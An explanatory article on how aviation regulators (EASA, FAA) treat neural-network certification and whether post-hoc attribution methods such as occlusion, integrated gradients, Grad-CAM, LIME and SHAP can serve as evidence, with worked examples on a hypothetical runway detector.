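# Post-hoc attribution methods as certification evidence for aviation neural networks

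## What aviation certification asks about a neural network

An attribution method assigns each part of a neural network's input a number for how much it contributed to one of the network's outputs. For a network that works on camera images, the result is usually a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image whose brightest regions contributed most. These methods are post-hoc, meaning that engineers apply them to a finished network without changing its computation. Aircraft makers now want to put neural networks on board, but an aviation authority must find a network safe enough before it may fly. That authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Whether a saliency map can count as evidence depends on what these authorities require an applicant to show.

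### The functions at stake

Most of these networks take images as input. A landing network locates the runway in a frame from a forward-facing camera, often by returning the pixel coordinates of its four corners. The runway's actual size and location are on record, so geometry can convert these coordinates into the aircraft's position relative to the runway. A taxiing network uses an image of the pavement ahead to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the taxiway centreline and the angle between its heading and that line. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer. A traffic-detection network searches the sky for other aircraft, which may cover only a few pixels when they are still far enough away for a warning to be useful. EASA's guidance on machine learning includes a landing system from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing among its worked examples.

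Collision avoidance networks take a few measurements as input rather than an image, such as the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and the two speeds. They output a score for each possible manoeuvre, such as a weak or strong left turn. The best-known examples are those for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu stores its advice in a very large table, and researchers trained small networks to reproduce the table in far less memory.

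This difference in inputs affects how an engineer can check an attribution. With five named quantities, the engineer can compare the share assigned to each with the physics of the encounter. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so someone has to interpret an attribution over a camera image as a whole pattern. Each attribution also covers only one output number, so a network that returns two coordinates for each of four corners yields eight maps per frame.

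### Where the trace from requirement to code breaks

Approval of conventional avionics software depends on a chain of documents. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, engineers derive software requirements from the system requirements, refine them until a programmer can write code from them, and record at every step which requirement each item comes from. An auditor can trace requirements forward to confirm that someone implemented and tested each one, and trace code back to find any that no requirement calls for, since such code could contain an unintended function.

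A trained network has nothing that engineers could link to the lower end of this record. They can still write a requirement that the system shall locate a runway from a given distance, but they do not write the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its answers. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many labelled examples until the errors are small, and no single weight corresponds to a runway edge or to a clause in the requirements. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* starts from the same observation. Conventional assurance assumes a designer who can explain every aspect of the design, but the designer of a learned system can neither derive the lowest-level requirements nor validate them against the level above. Failure analysis is also harder, because engineers must list the ways a component can go wrong and may be unable to identify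 a network's anomalous behaviour beforehand.

The networks at issue here are deterministic. Once training ends, their weights no longer change, and they compute the same answer from the same image every time. The FAA accordingly treats such "learned" systems as fixed and deterministic, and distinguishes them from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) is among the accounts that mistakenly attribute the certification problem to a lack of determinism. It argues that DO-178C presupposes software that gives the same output for the same input, and that a neural network trained on data does not meet this condition. The trained network instead lacks a reason, stated in terms of the requirements, for giving a particular answer to a particular image. Attribution methods appeal to certification engineers because they supply something that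 resembles such a reason.

### Learning assurance

EASA substitutes learning assurance for the missing trace. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, the term means the planned activities a developer uses to show that it has found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, keep working under disturbances, and generalise to inputs that were not in its training data.

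The burden of proof therefore moves from the code to the data and training. The developer first states the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the component is meant to work. For a landing network, these might be a range of distances and approach angles, certain kinds of runway, and limits on light and weather. The developer then shows that the data represent this domain, trains the model, and tests it on images not used in training. After engineers convert the trained model into the inference model, the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware, they check it again because the conversion can alter the results. Engineers draw conventional development as a V, with requirements running down one side and tests up the other. The new process is shaped like a W, which *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes as one V for design and validation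 and another for implementation and verification on the target hardware.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog commentary on EASA's latest draft, the agency calls the declared domain a "proxy" for traceability. The developer cannot point to the rule behind an output, but can show that the system produced it within the domain it was prepared for. This is a real constraint, but a looser one than tracing each line of code to a requirement. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that statistical testing alone cannot supply the missing assurance, since no finite test set certifies correct behaviour across a large input space. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA has set objectives without regulatory guidelines on the methods for meeting them.

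Aviation grades components by development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it has no effect on safety. EASA will not at first accept networks trained on labelled examples at levels A or B, and it does not allow applicants to lower the level of a machine-learning item below what the safety assessment assigns. For now, it will therefore not accept a landing network whose own failure could destroy the aircraft, even if the applicant supplies explanations of the network's outputs.

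### What EASA wants from an explanation

EASA concedes in Issue 02 that even a complete learning assurance process may leave the inner design of a complex model insufficiently transparent. Explainability is meant to partly compensate for this. The agency defines it as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing.

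What counts as suitable depends on the audience. Issue 02 lists the engineers who develop a system, the authorities who approve it, the pilots and controllers who work with it, and the maintenance staff and investigators who later analyse what it did. Pilots and controllers need brief information that helps them anticipate the system's behaviour during use. EASA calls this operational explainability and treats it separately, as a matter of human factors. The other groups want a detailed view of how the system works internally. EASA calls this development and post-ops explainability, and has moved it next to learning assurance. A saliency map in a certification file falls into this second category. The purposes EASA lists for it include establishing causal relationships between the model's input and output, finding the model's boundaries, exposing bias in the data and model, and supporting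 certification.

Three objectives set out the applicant's work. EXP-01 asks for a list of all stakeholders other than end users who need explanations, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. Under EXP-02 the applicant describes what each of them needs, and under EXP-03 it identifies and documents the methods that satisfy those needs. The most specific demand comes in the anticipated means of compliance for EXP-02, that is, in the way of meeting the objective that EASA foresees. The need for explainability should at least support these goals:

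- strengthening the input-output link;
- detection of residual bias in the trained or inference model;
- absence of unintended behaviours.

The agency describes each goal in a single line. The motive about causal relationships best explains the input-output link. For a landing network, the link would mean evidence that the reported corners move because the runway in the image moves, and would stay put if only the scenery changed. Residual bias is the bias that remains after the developer has checked and balanced the data. If nearly every training image shows a runway with approach lights, the network may have learned to find the lights and guess the runway's position from them, and it will then fail at an airfield that has none. The lights would then be a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but isn't a valid reason for it.

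The absence of unintended behaviours is much harder to support, because it is a negative claim about every input in the domain. A saliency map concerns one output for one image, and EASA classes post-hoc explanations as local. An applicant who uses saliency maps to argue that a network has no unintended behaviours must explain how a finite set of maps covers every approach the aircraft may fly. Test sets have the same limitation, but they at least provide statistics on how often the network errs.

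Issue 02 separates methods that explain the model as a whole from methods that explain a single output. For the whole model, it mentions pictures of what a network's filters respond to, generative methods, and the inputs that most strongly activate parts of the network. For single outputs, it lists local approximation, activation visualisation and saliency maps, and refers readers to CoDANN II, a 2021 report by EASA and Daedalean. The widely used techniques Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP fall within these families or close to them.

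The list gives applicants limited guidance. EASA calls the material "illustrative", says that it applies particularly to computer vision with convolutional networks (the standard type for images), and expects it to change with research and standardisation. It is therefore a poor guide for collision avoidance networks, which do not take images as input. EXP-03 also sets no score, test or threshold for how good an explanation has to be. A company that picks a saliency method from the list must still justify to the authority that the method meets the need.

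EASA also makes learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability, which it calls "impractical" without the confidence in performance and intended behaviour that learning assurance provides. Yet it expects explainability methods to support the objectives of learning assurance. These positions are consistent, despite their apparent circularity, if explanations can add to the evidence from data management and testing but cannot replace any of it. A sensible-looking attribution map would then not make up for poor test results.

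Some of the agency's explainability objectives can be met without attribution methods. EXP-04 to EXP-08 call for a system that indicates its level of confidence in an output, monitors whether its inputs stay within the ODD and its outputs within their performance limits, and records the results.

### Where the European rules stand

None of this is binding yet. EASA presents Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives, not as definitive guidance, although it may apply the document to an individual project through a Certification Review Item, which covers matters particular to that project. On 10 November 2025, EASA published the first text from its formal rulemaking, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the elements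 of the proposed framework, alongside technical robustness and safety risk mitigation.

The comment period closed in March 2026. On 10 September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the proposal was still awaiting the agency's responses. A second NPA, which will apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation, was also still to come.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. The new edition adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, its introduction still separates operational from development explainability. In September the agency still called the edition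 a proposal, so Issue 02 remained the last completed one.

That reference comes from a short paper that EASA (2026) wrote for the civil aviation directors of Asia and the Pacific to describe its approach. The paper also suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants. The questions under AI assurance cover data selection and labelling, verification, generalisation and robustness. Explanations appear under the human role, along with alerts, override and training. The paper is a discussion paper for foreign regulators and does not set requirements, but little in it would encourage an applicant to rely mainly on saliency maps.

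### The FAA and the industry standard

The FAA, the American authority, has committed itself to less. In its roadmap, it expects the existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for learned systems. These require equipment to perform its intended function and designers to reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level. The FAA says that the types of evidence for AI are not settled in advance and that a single guideline for all applications might not be feasible. The agency and companies are to gain experience through individual projects, with issue papers written for each, starting with functions whose failure would be minor.

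According to the roadmap, no information beyond the relation of inputs to outputs could explain the internal dynamics of a system developed from data. The remedies it discusses are formal methods, new testing tools and extensive stress testing. In a separate research plan, the FAA lists "explainability" among the challenges that existing software assurance practice does not address. A company could still use attribution results in an American certification project, on terms it works out with the FAA for that project.

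Both authorities look to ED-324/ARP6983, a standard that industry is writing with them through a joint committee of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, and its American counterpart, SAE International. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* expects regulators to recognise the standard as a means of compliance, so a company that followed it would satisfy the corresponding rules. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft to an FAA meeting, contrasts conventional designs, which people make for other people and can explain and audit, with models whose complex design people cannot directly understand.

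The draft addresses this contrast mainly through requirements on performance, data quality and process. The presentation equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and accepted error. The first issue covers only supervised learning completed before deployment, applies to airborne equipment only up to assurance level C, and excludes human factors. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot. In August 2025 it aimed to publish in June 2026, but it missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's own listing, marks the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and the companion document on use cases has a target of June 2027.

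### Faithful and plausible explanations

EASA's definition requires information that is both understandable and reliable, but an attribution can easily be one without the other. Researchers call the first quality plausibility, meaning that the attribution looks sensible to a person, and the second faithfulness, meaning that it matches what the network uses.

In a hypothetical example, a network correctly places all four corners of a runway in an image taken on approach. The saliency map for one corner highlights the runway's white edge lines and the threshold, the line where the usable runway begins. Any pilot would agree that these are the right places to look, so the map is plausible. An engineer then paints over the lines and threshold in the colour of the asphalt, and the reported corner hardly moves. When the engineer restores them and removes the approach lights in front of the runway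 instead, the corner jumps by forty pixels. Unless the retouching itself caused the jump, the network was relying on the lights, and the map was unfaithful because it highlighted the features a pilot would use instead.

A different method, applied to the same frame, might produce a map that highlights the approach lights but not the runway. In this example, the second map is the faithful one. It reveals the residual bias that developers should look for under EXP-02, early enough for them to collect images of unlit runways and retrain the network. A reviewer could easily dismiss it as noise. An authority that judged by eye would accept the first map and question the second, although both describe the same network.

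## How saliency maps, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP are computed

Two attribution methods can produce different maps of the same frame even when both work as designed, because they compute different quantities. Each method needs a single output number to explain and a rule for what counts as removing part of the image. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the main families of methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that none is free of such assumptions. An authority therefore needs the settings that produced a heat map to tell what its colours measure.

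Simple arithmetic on a made-up detector shows how much the definition matters. The detector takes in three regions of an image: the runway surface R, the approach lights L and the surrounding terrain T. Each variable is 1 if the region is visible and 0 if a mask hides it, and the detector's score is

score = 0.5R + 0.3RL + 0.1T

The product RL means the lights raise the score only when the runway surface is also visible. The score is 0.9 when all three regions are visible and 0 when none are. Since the formula is fully known, any difference between the methods' results for this detector comes from how the methods are defined.

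### Occlusion

The most direct approach is to cover part of the image and run the network again. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded, for each position, the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. The share of a region is the drop that follows when the square hides it:

share of region i = f(x) − f(x with region i covered)

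Occlusion moves a rectangle across the image, covering one part at a time, and measures how the output under study changes. In one photograph, covering a Pomeranian's face made the probability of "Pomeranian" fall sharply, and the classifier's top answer changed to "tennis ball" because there was also a ball in the picture. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the report to which EASA refers applicants, shows the same procedure on a photograph of a helicopter. The rectangle has the image's mean colour, and the probability of "helicopter" in the three example frames is 1.00, 0.91 and 0.99.

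Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals, but it needs many runs. A 32-pixel square that moves in steps of 8 pixels over an image 224 pixels wide and high has 625 positions, and each requires one run. The user chooses the square's size, step and fill. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), Zhou and colleagues used random pixel values instead of grey. The fill matters for a landing network because a grey square on grass looks rather like a strip of asphalt.

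In the three-region example, covering the runway surface lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1, covering the lights lowers it to 0.6, and covering the terrain lowers it to 0.8. The shares are therefore 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. They add up to 1.2, more than the score of 0.9, because 0.3 of the score depends on the runway and lights both being visible, and occlusion counts that 0.3 in both shares. Occlusion can also understate a region's contribution. If a network can find the runway from either its left or right edge line alone, covering one line changes nothing, so both receive a share of zero.

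### Gradients and guided backpropagation

A gradient replaces the grey square with a very small change in each pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the case of a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so that the size of a weight tells how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to one particular image a linear model approximates it:

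f(x) ≈ w · x + b, with w = ∂f/∂x at that image

Each entry of w is the rate at which the output changes with one colour value of one pixel. Simonyan and colleagues set each pixel's brightness in the map to the largest absolute value among its three entries. The calculation takes one backward pass through the network, the same procedure that training uses to adjust weights, but extended to the input pixels.

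The user decides whether to keep the gradient's sign, how to combine the colour channels, and whether to explain the raw score or the probability computed from it. A class's probability can rise merely because other classes' scores fall, so Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores.

A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input at one point, which can differ greatly from how much that input contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example in which the output rises linearly from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only input that could have raised the output to 1. Similarly, when a runway detector's score is already at its maximum, slightly brightening the runway's edge lines doesn't change the score, so the gradient makes the lines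 look irrelevant.

The three-region detector has no such flat stretch. If each variable can take any value between 0 and 1, representing how visible its region is, the gradients with all three regions fully visible are again 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. They match the occlusion results here only because the score is linear in each variable when the others are held fixed.

Some variants modify the gradient after it is computed. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image with random noise added, which removes much of the speckle in raw gradient maps. The strength of the noise is another setting the user must choose. Sarpong and Commey point out that averaging absolute values, as many users do, yields a map that is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model.

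Guided backpropagation changes how the backward pass treats rectified linear units (ReLUs), which most image networks contain. A ReLU passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An ordinary backward pass lets a signal through a ReLU wherever its forward input was positive. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) added the condition that the backward signal must also be positive. If a unit's forward input was 2 and the backward signal is −0.3, the ordinary gradient passes on −0.3 and guided backpropagation passes on 0.

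The method produces much sharper pictures and still needs only one backward pass. But Springenberg and colleagues note that it does not compute a true gradient, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, add that it cannot identify anything that lowers the output. For example, it would not show that a patch of glare had lowered a landing network's confidence score for a runway.

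### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to deal with flat stretches. The user picks a baseline x′, an image that stands for the absence of any signal, and blends it gradually into the real image x along a straight line. The method collects the gradient at every point of the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the one-variable example above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives a share of 1, which is the whole rise in output. In general, the shares add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the small changes along a path gives the total change between its ends.

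In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the result within 5 per cent, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check that the shares add up to the difference between the two outputs, and to increase the number of steps if they do not. This check is worth requesting from an applicant because it takes little effort and can expose a badly executed calculation, although it does not test whether the baseline was sensible.

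For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image as the baseline, though they note that an image of pure noise would represent the absence of objects equally well. The choice affects the map through the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a black baseline, this factor is near zero for dark pixels and largest for white ones, so dark asphalt receives almost no attribution even if the network relies on it, while white runway markings are weighted most heavily. A pilot would find such a map convincing partly because of the baseline. Other options include a blurred copy of the frame, the average training image, or averaging the results over many training images used as baselines.

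In the three-region example, the path from everything masked to everything visible gives the runway surface 0.65, the lights 0.15 and the third region 0.1. The lights' gradient is 0.3R, which grows from 0 to 0.3 along the path and averages 0.15. If only the runway surface is visible in the baseline, the lights' gradient is 0.3 throughout, and the shares become 0, 0.3 and 0.1. They add up to 0.4, the difference between the full image's score of 0.9 and the baseline's score of 0.5. Both sets of shares are correct. The second is based on a comparison with an unlit runway, which may be the comparison an engineer worried about unlit airfields needs.

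### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on the network's internal layers and leaves the individual pixels alone. A convolutional network turns the image into a stack of grids, called channels, in which each channel records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. In late layers these patterns can be whole parts of objects. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer because it combines such patterns with some remaining information about position. They compute a weight for each channel k by averaging, over all Z cells of the grid, the gradient of the output y with respect to the channel's values Aₖ:

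aₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all cells (i, j)

They then add the channels together with these weights, cell by cell, and set negative totals to zero:

map(i, j) = max(0, Σ aₖ Aₖ(i, j)), summed over all channels k

Suppose one channel responds to painted lines and has weight 0.6, while another responds to grass and has weight −0.2. A cell where the two channels have values 2 and 1 gets 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.0. A cell where they have values 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which is set to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues set negative totals to 0 because these cells probably belong to other classes, and they found that maps without this step located objects less well.

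Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass, typically a tenth or less of the computation occlusion needs. The main choice is which layer to use. Selvaraju and colleagues report that in ResNets, a common family of very deep networks, the maps get progressively worse at distinguishing classes at shallower layers. The map is also coarse, only 14 by 14 cells for the widely used VGG network, and software smoothly enlarges it to the size of the photograph. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, to restore fine detail. That detail comes entirely from guided backpropagation, so it is subject to any weaknesses of that method.

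Grad-CAM cannot be computed for the three-region detector because the detector has no internal channels. Grad-CAM maps also don't sum to a fixed total, and most users rescale each map so that its highest value appears red, which makes a map of weak responses look the same as a map of strong ones.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, replaces the network in the neighbourhood of one input with a simple model that a person can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016. For an image, the procedure first divides the frame into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, because changing single pixels would have no visible effect on the output. It then produces many copies of the frame with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, runs the network on each copy, and fits a linear model

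g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wᵣzᵣ

in which zᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is greyed out. The coefficients wᵢ are the shares. The fit gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. As Cima and colleagues set out, LIME looks for the model that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), summed over the masks z

where π(z) is the weight of a mask and Ω is a penalty for complexity, for instance on the number of superpixels with a coefficient other than zero. In words, the simple model should imitate the network closely near this image and still be short enough to understand.

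With LIME, the user chooses how to divide the image into superpixels, what colour to put over the masked parts, how quickly a sample's weight falls with distance, how many superpixels to keep, and how many masked copies to draw. Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega (2021), in *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, warn that the results of such methods vary with the sample, so two runs on the same frame can give different attributions unless the engineer fixes the random seed. According to Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, LIME also assumes that the network is roughly linear in a small area around the input, which the procedure does not guarantee. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly object that the network's output may be flat across the whole sampled neighbourhood, in which case LIME fails in the same way as the plain gradient.

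Three regions allow only eight masks, so the example needs no sampling. If all eight are weighted equally, the best-fitting model has coefficients of 0.65, 0.15 and 0.1 and an intercept b of −0.075. With all three regions visible, it predicts 0.825 instead of the true score of 0.9, because a linear model cannot reproduce the product RL.

Changing the weights of the copies changes the coefficients. If each masked region halves a copy's weight, the coefficients become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. As the weight falls off more steeply, they approach 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, which is the occlusion result. The coefficient for the lights can therefore be anywhere between 0.15 and 0.3, depending on a weighting that few readers of a heat map would think to ask about.

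### SHAP and Shapley values

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture. The features are the players, and a coalition S is a set of features that are present while the rest are absent. The value v(S) is the network's output in that situation. The share of feature i is a weighted average of what it adds to every coalition it could join:

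φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all coalitions S without i

Here d is the number of features and |S| is the number of features in the coalition. With these weights, the Shapley value of feature i is the change in the output when feature i is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time.

The three regions can become visible in six orders. The lights add 0.3 in the three orders where they come after the runway surface and nothing in the other three, so their average contribution is 0.15. The runway surface adds 0.5 when it comes before the lights and 0.8 when it comes after them, so its average is 0.65. The terrain always adds 0.1. The three averages sum to 0.9, exactly the score, because the contributions in any single order add up to the change from nothing visible to everything visible.

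| Method | Runway surface | Approach lights | Terrain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, or gradient with everything visible | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Shapley values | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Linear fit, all masks equal | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Linear fit, weight halved for each masked region | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Integrated gradients, everything masked as baseline | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
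| Integrated gradients, only the runway visible as baseline | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The approach lights count twice as much under occlusion (0.3) as under Shapley values (0.15), although the detector is the same in every row. A company could report 0.15 to show that its network hardly relies on approach lights, and a critic could correctly report 0.3. The Shapley value is lower because it splits the credit for a joint effect equally between the lights and the runway surface. Occlusion measures how far the detector's score drops if the lights fail while everything else stays in view, so an authority concerned about unlit airfields needs the occlusion figure.

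Three of the rows agree partly because of the example chosen. An equally weighted linear fit matches the Shapley values as long as features interact only in pairs. If the last 0.3 had depended on all three regions at once, the Shapley rule would have given each region 0.1 of it, and the fit only 0.075. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also differ. For example, when the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, integrated gradients attribute the whole change to the first input, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who constructed this case, call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

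The computation needed for exact Shapley values doubles with every added feature, because d features form 2^d coalitions. Sarpong and Commey consider exact values generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. An image cut into 50 superpixels already has more than a thousand trillion coalitions, so software estimates the average from a sample. It can do this by drawing random feature orders, but halving the typical error then takes four times as many orders.

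KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, samples masks and fits a linear model as LIME does. Instead of weighting masks by distance, it gives a mask that leaves k of d features visible the weight (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)], where C(d, k) is the number of such masks. It also forces the fit to be exact for the fully masked and fully visible inputs. When all masks are included, the fit returns the exact Shapley values. With three regions, the six masks that hide one or two regions each get a weight of one third.

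SHAP values can be computed exactly for collision avoidance networks with five inputs, because a computer can evaluate all 32 coalitions almost instantly. It is harder to choose a value that represents an absent measurement. Much software uses zero as the default baseline, but a distance of zero to the other aircraft represents a collision rather than the absence of that aircraft.

The same difficulty is subtler for images, and Sarpong and Commey consider the definition of v(S) often the most consequential choice. The interventional version fills absent features with reference values, regardless of what remains visible. This can produce frames that no camera would record, and the network's behaviour on them may mean little. The conditional version averages the output over the images that are likely given the visible features. This keeps the inputs realistic but mixes up features that occur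 together.

If the lights were visible in exactly those training images that show a runway, the conditional version of SHAP would give the lights and the runway surface equal shares regardless of which the network used, because seeing either one reveals the other. Researchers disagree on which version to prefer. The interventional version is better for detecting residual bias, one of EASA's goals, because that requires separating a spurious cue from the real one it accompanies.

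### When the output is a box or a coordinate

Most of these methods were developed for classifiers, where the number to explain is the score of the winning class. An object detector, such as one that looks for other aircraft, returns many candidate boxes, each with four coordinates and a set of class scores, so the user must pick one box and one of its numbers to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) computed separate maps for the class score and for each box coordinate, using guided backpropagation and integrated gradients with and without SmoothGrad. They kept their evaluation set small partly because so many maps took a long time to compute, and the test that randomized the detectors' weights used 15 images.

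Methods that mask parts of the image face a further problem. The detector may return a different list of boxes for every masked copy, and nothing in the output identifies which new box corresponds to the old one. D-RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues published in 2021, solves this with a similarity score. It generates several thousand random masks, made from small grids of visible and hidden cells that it enlarges and blurs at the edges, and runs the detector on each masked frame. It compares every box in the new list with the box under study by multiplying three numbers:

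similarity = overlap of the two boxes × agreement of their class scores × objectness of the new box

Objectness is the detector's estimate of how likely the box is to contain any object. The score of the best match in each list becomes that mask's weight, and the map is the weighted sum of all the masks. Regions are bright if the detector tends to find the same box whenever they are visible. The method needs no access to the detector's internals, so an authority could apply it to a supplier's sealed component. But because the similarity is a product, the map cannot be used to tell whether masking the approach lights moved the box or the detector's confidence fell, a difference that is essential for landing.

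Grad-CAM requires only that the output be differentiable, so users can apply it to the score or a coordinate of a single box. A box usually depends on a small part of the grid, but Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients into one weight aₖ and applies it everywhere, so the map also highlights a second aircraft elsewhere in the frame if it excites the same channels. Variants for detectors therefore keep the gradients' positions. ODAM, by Zhao and Chan (2023), multiplies each channel, cell by cell, by its lightly smoothed gradient and produces a separate map for each predicted quantity of each box.

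The corner coordinates returned by a landing network have no natural zero, unlike a class score, where zero means that the object is absent. Suppose the network places a runway corner in pixel column 412 and returns column 320 for a uniform grey image. Integrated gradients and Shapley values then divide the difference of 92 columns among the parts of the frame. If the corner is instead in column 320 and the network locates it correctly, the shares must add up to zero, whatever parts of the frame it used.

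The sign is equally arbitrary. Grad-CAM discards negative totals, which for a column number come from regions that move the predicted corner left. If the engineers had counted columns from the right-hand edge, the same network would have produced a map of exactly the regions that the first map left out. A user can avoid this by keeping both signs, or by covering each region and measuring how far the predicted corner moves in any direction. The second option is occlusion measured in pixels, which is useful because a requirement on position accuracy uses the same unit.

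An engineer can also choose whether to explain the runway corners the network predicts or the aircraft position calculated from them. The safety of the landing depends on the aircraft's sideways deviation and height, not on any single corner. If the position calculation is differentiable, the engineer can attach it to the network and explain the deviation directly. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are also linear, so the map for a difference between two coordinates, such as the runway's apparent width, equals the difference between their maps. Neither approach works with maps that discard the sign of each attribution.

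The amount of computation also changes. Occlusion and LIME can reuse the same masked runs for all eight coordinates. Integrated gradients needs a separate backward pass for each coordinate at every step, so 20 to 300 steps require 160 to 2,400 backward passes per frame.

### A narrow runway on a coarse grid

From three nautical miles away, a runway 45 metres wide covers about half a degree of the camera's view. In an image 1,024 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view, that is about seven pixels. If the network first shrinks the frame to 224 pixels wide, the runway covers fewer than two pixels.

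VGG's final 14-by-14 grid divides a 224-pixel image into cells 16 pixels wide. The whole width of a distant runway fits into one cell, together with the grass on both sides and probably some of the approach lights. A Grad-CAM map can therefore show that the network responds to something near the runway threshold, but not whether it responds to the edge lines or the lights, which is what a search for residual bias needs to establish. Smooth enlargement makes this limitation hard to notice because it removes the cell borders and leaves a blurred spot centred on the runway. Each cell also depends on an area of the image much larger than its own 16 pixels, so the features that activate it may lie outside the spot.

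An earlier layer has a finer grid. The aircraft detector that Cima and colleagues use as an illustration takes images of 512 by 512 pixels and has an intermediate layer of 128 by 128 cells, each four pixels wide, so a seven-pixel runway covers about two cells. However, earlier layers respond to simpler patterns such as edges and corners, which occur all over an airfield, so the weights are less specific to runways. Cropping the frame around the runway and enlarging it can also help, but only if the network processes such enlarged crops in flight, because otherwise the map explains its response to an input it never receives.

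### Vision transformers

Newer image networks are often vision transformers, which lack the usual convolutional channels. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Each layer updates every token with information from the others, in proportions called attention weights.

Many published attribution maps show little more than attention weights. Attention rollout, a method from 2020, averages the weights in each layer and adds a term for the information that a token keeps from its own previous state. It then multiplies the results through all layers to estimate how much of each patch reaches the output. The method gives the same map for every output, so all eight corner coordinates would have the same map. Sundararajan and colleagues had earlier objected that, in recurrent networks, attention is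 only one of several routes by which an input influences the output. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) made the maps specific to one output by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of that output and keeping the positive products.

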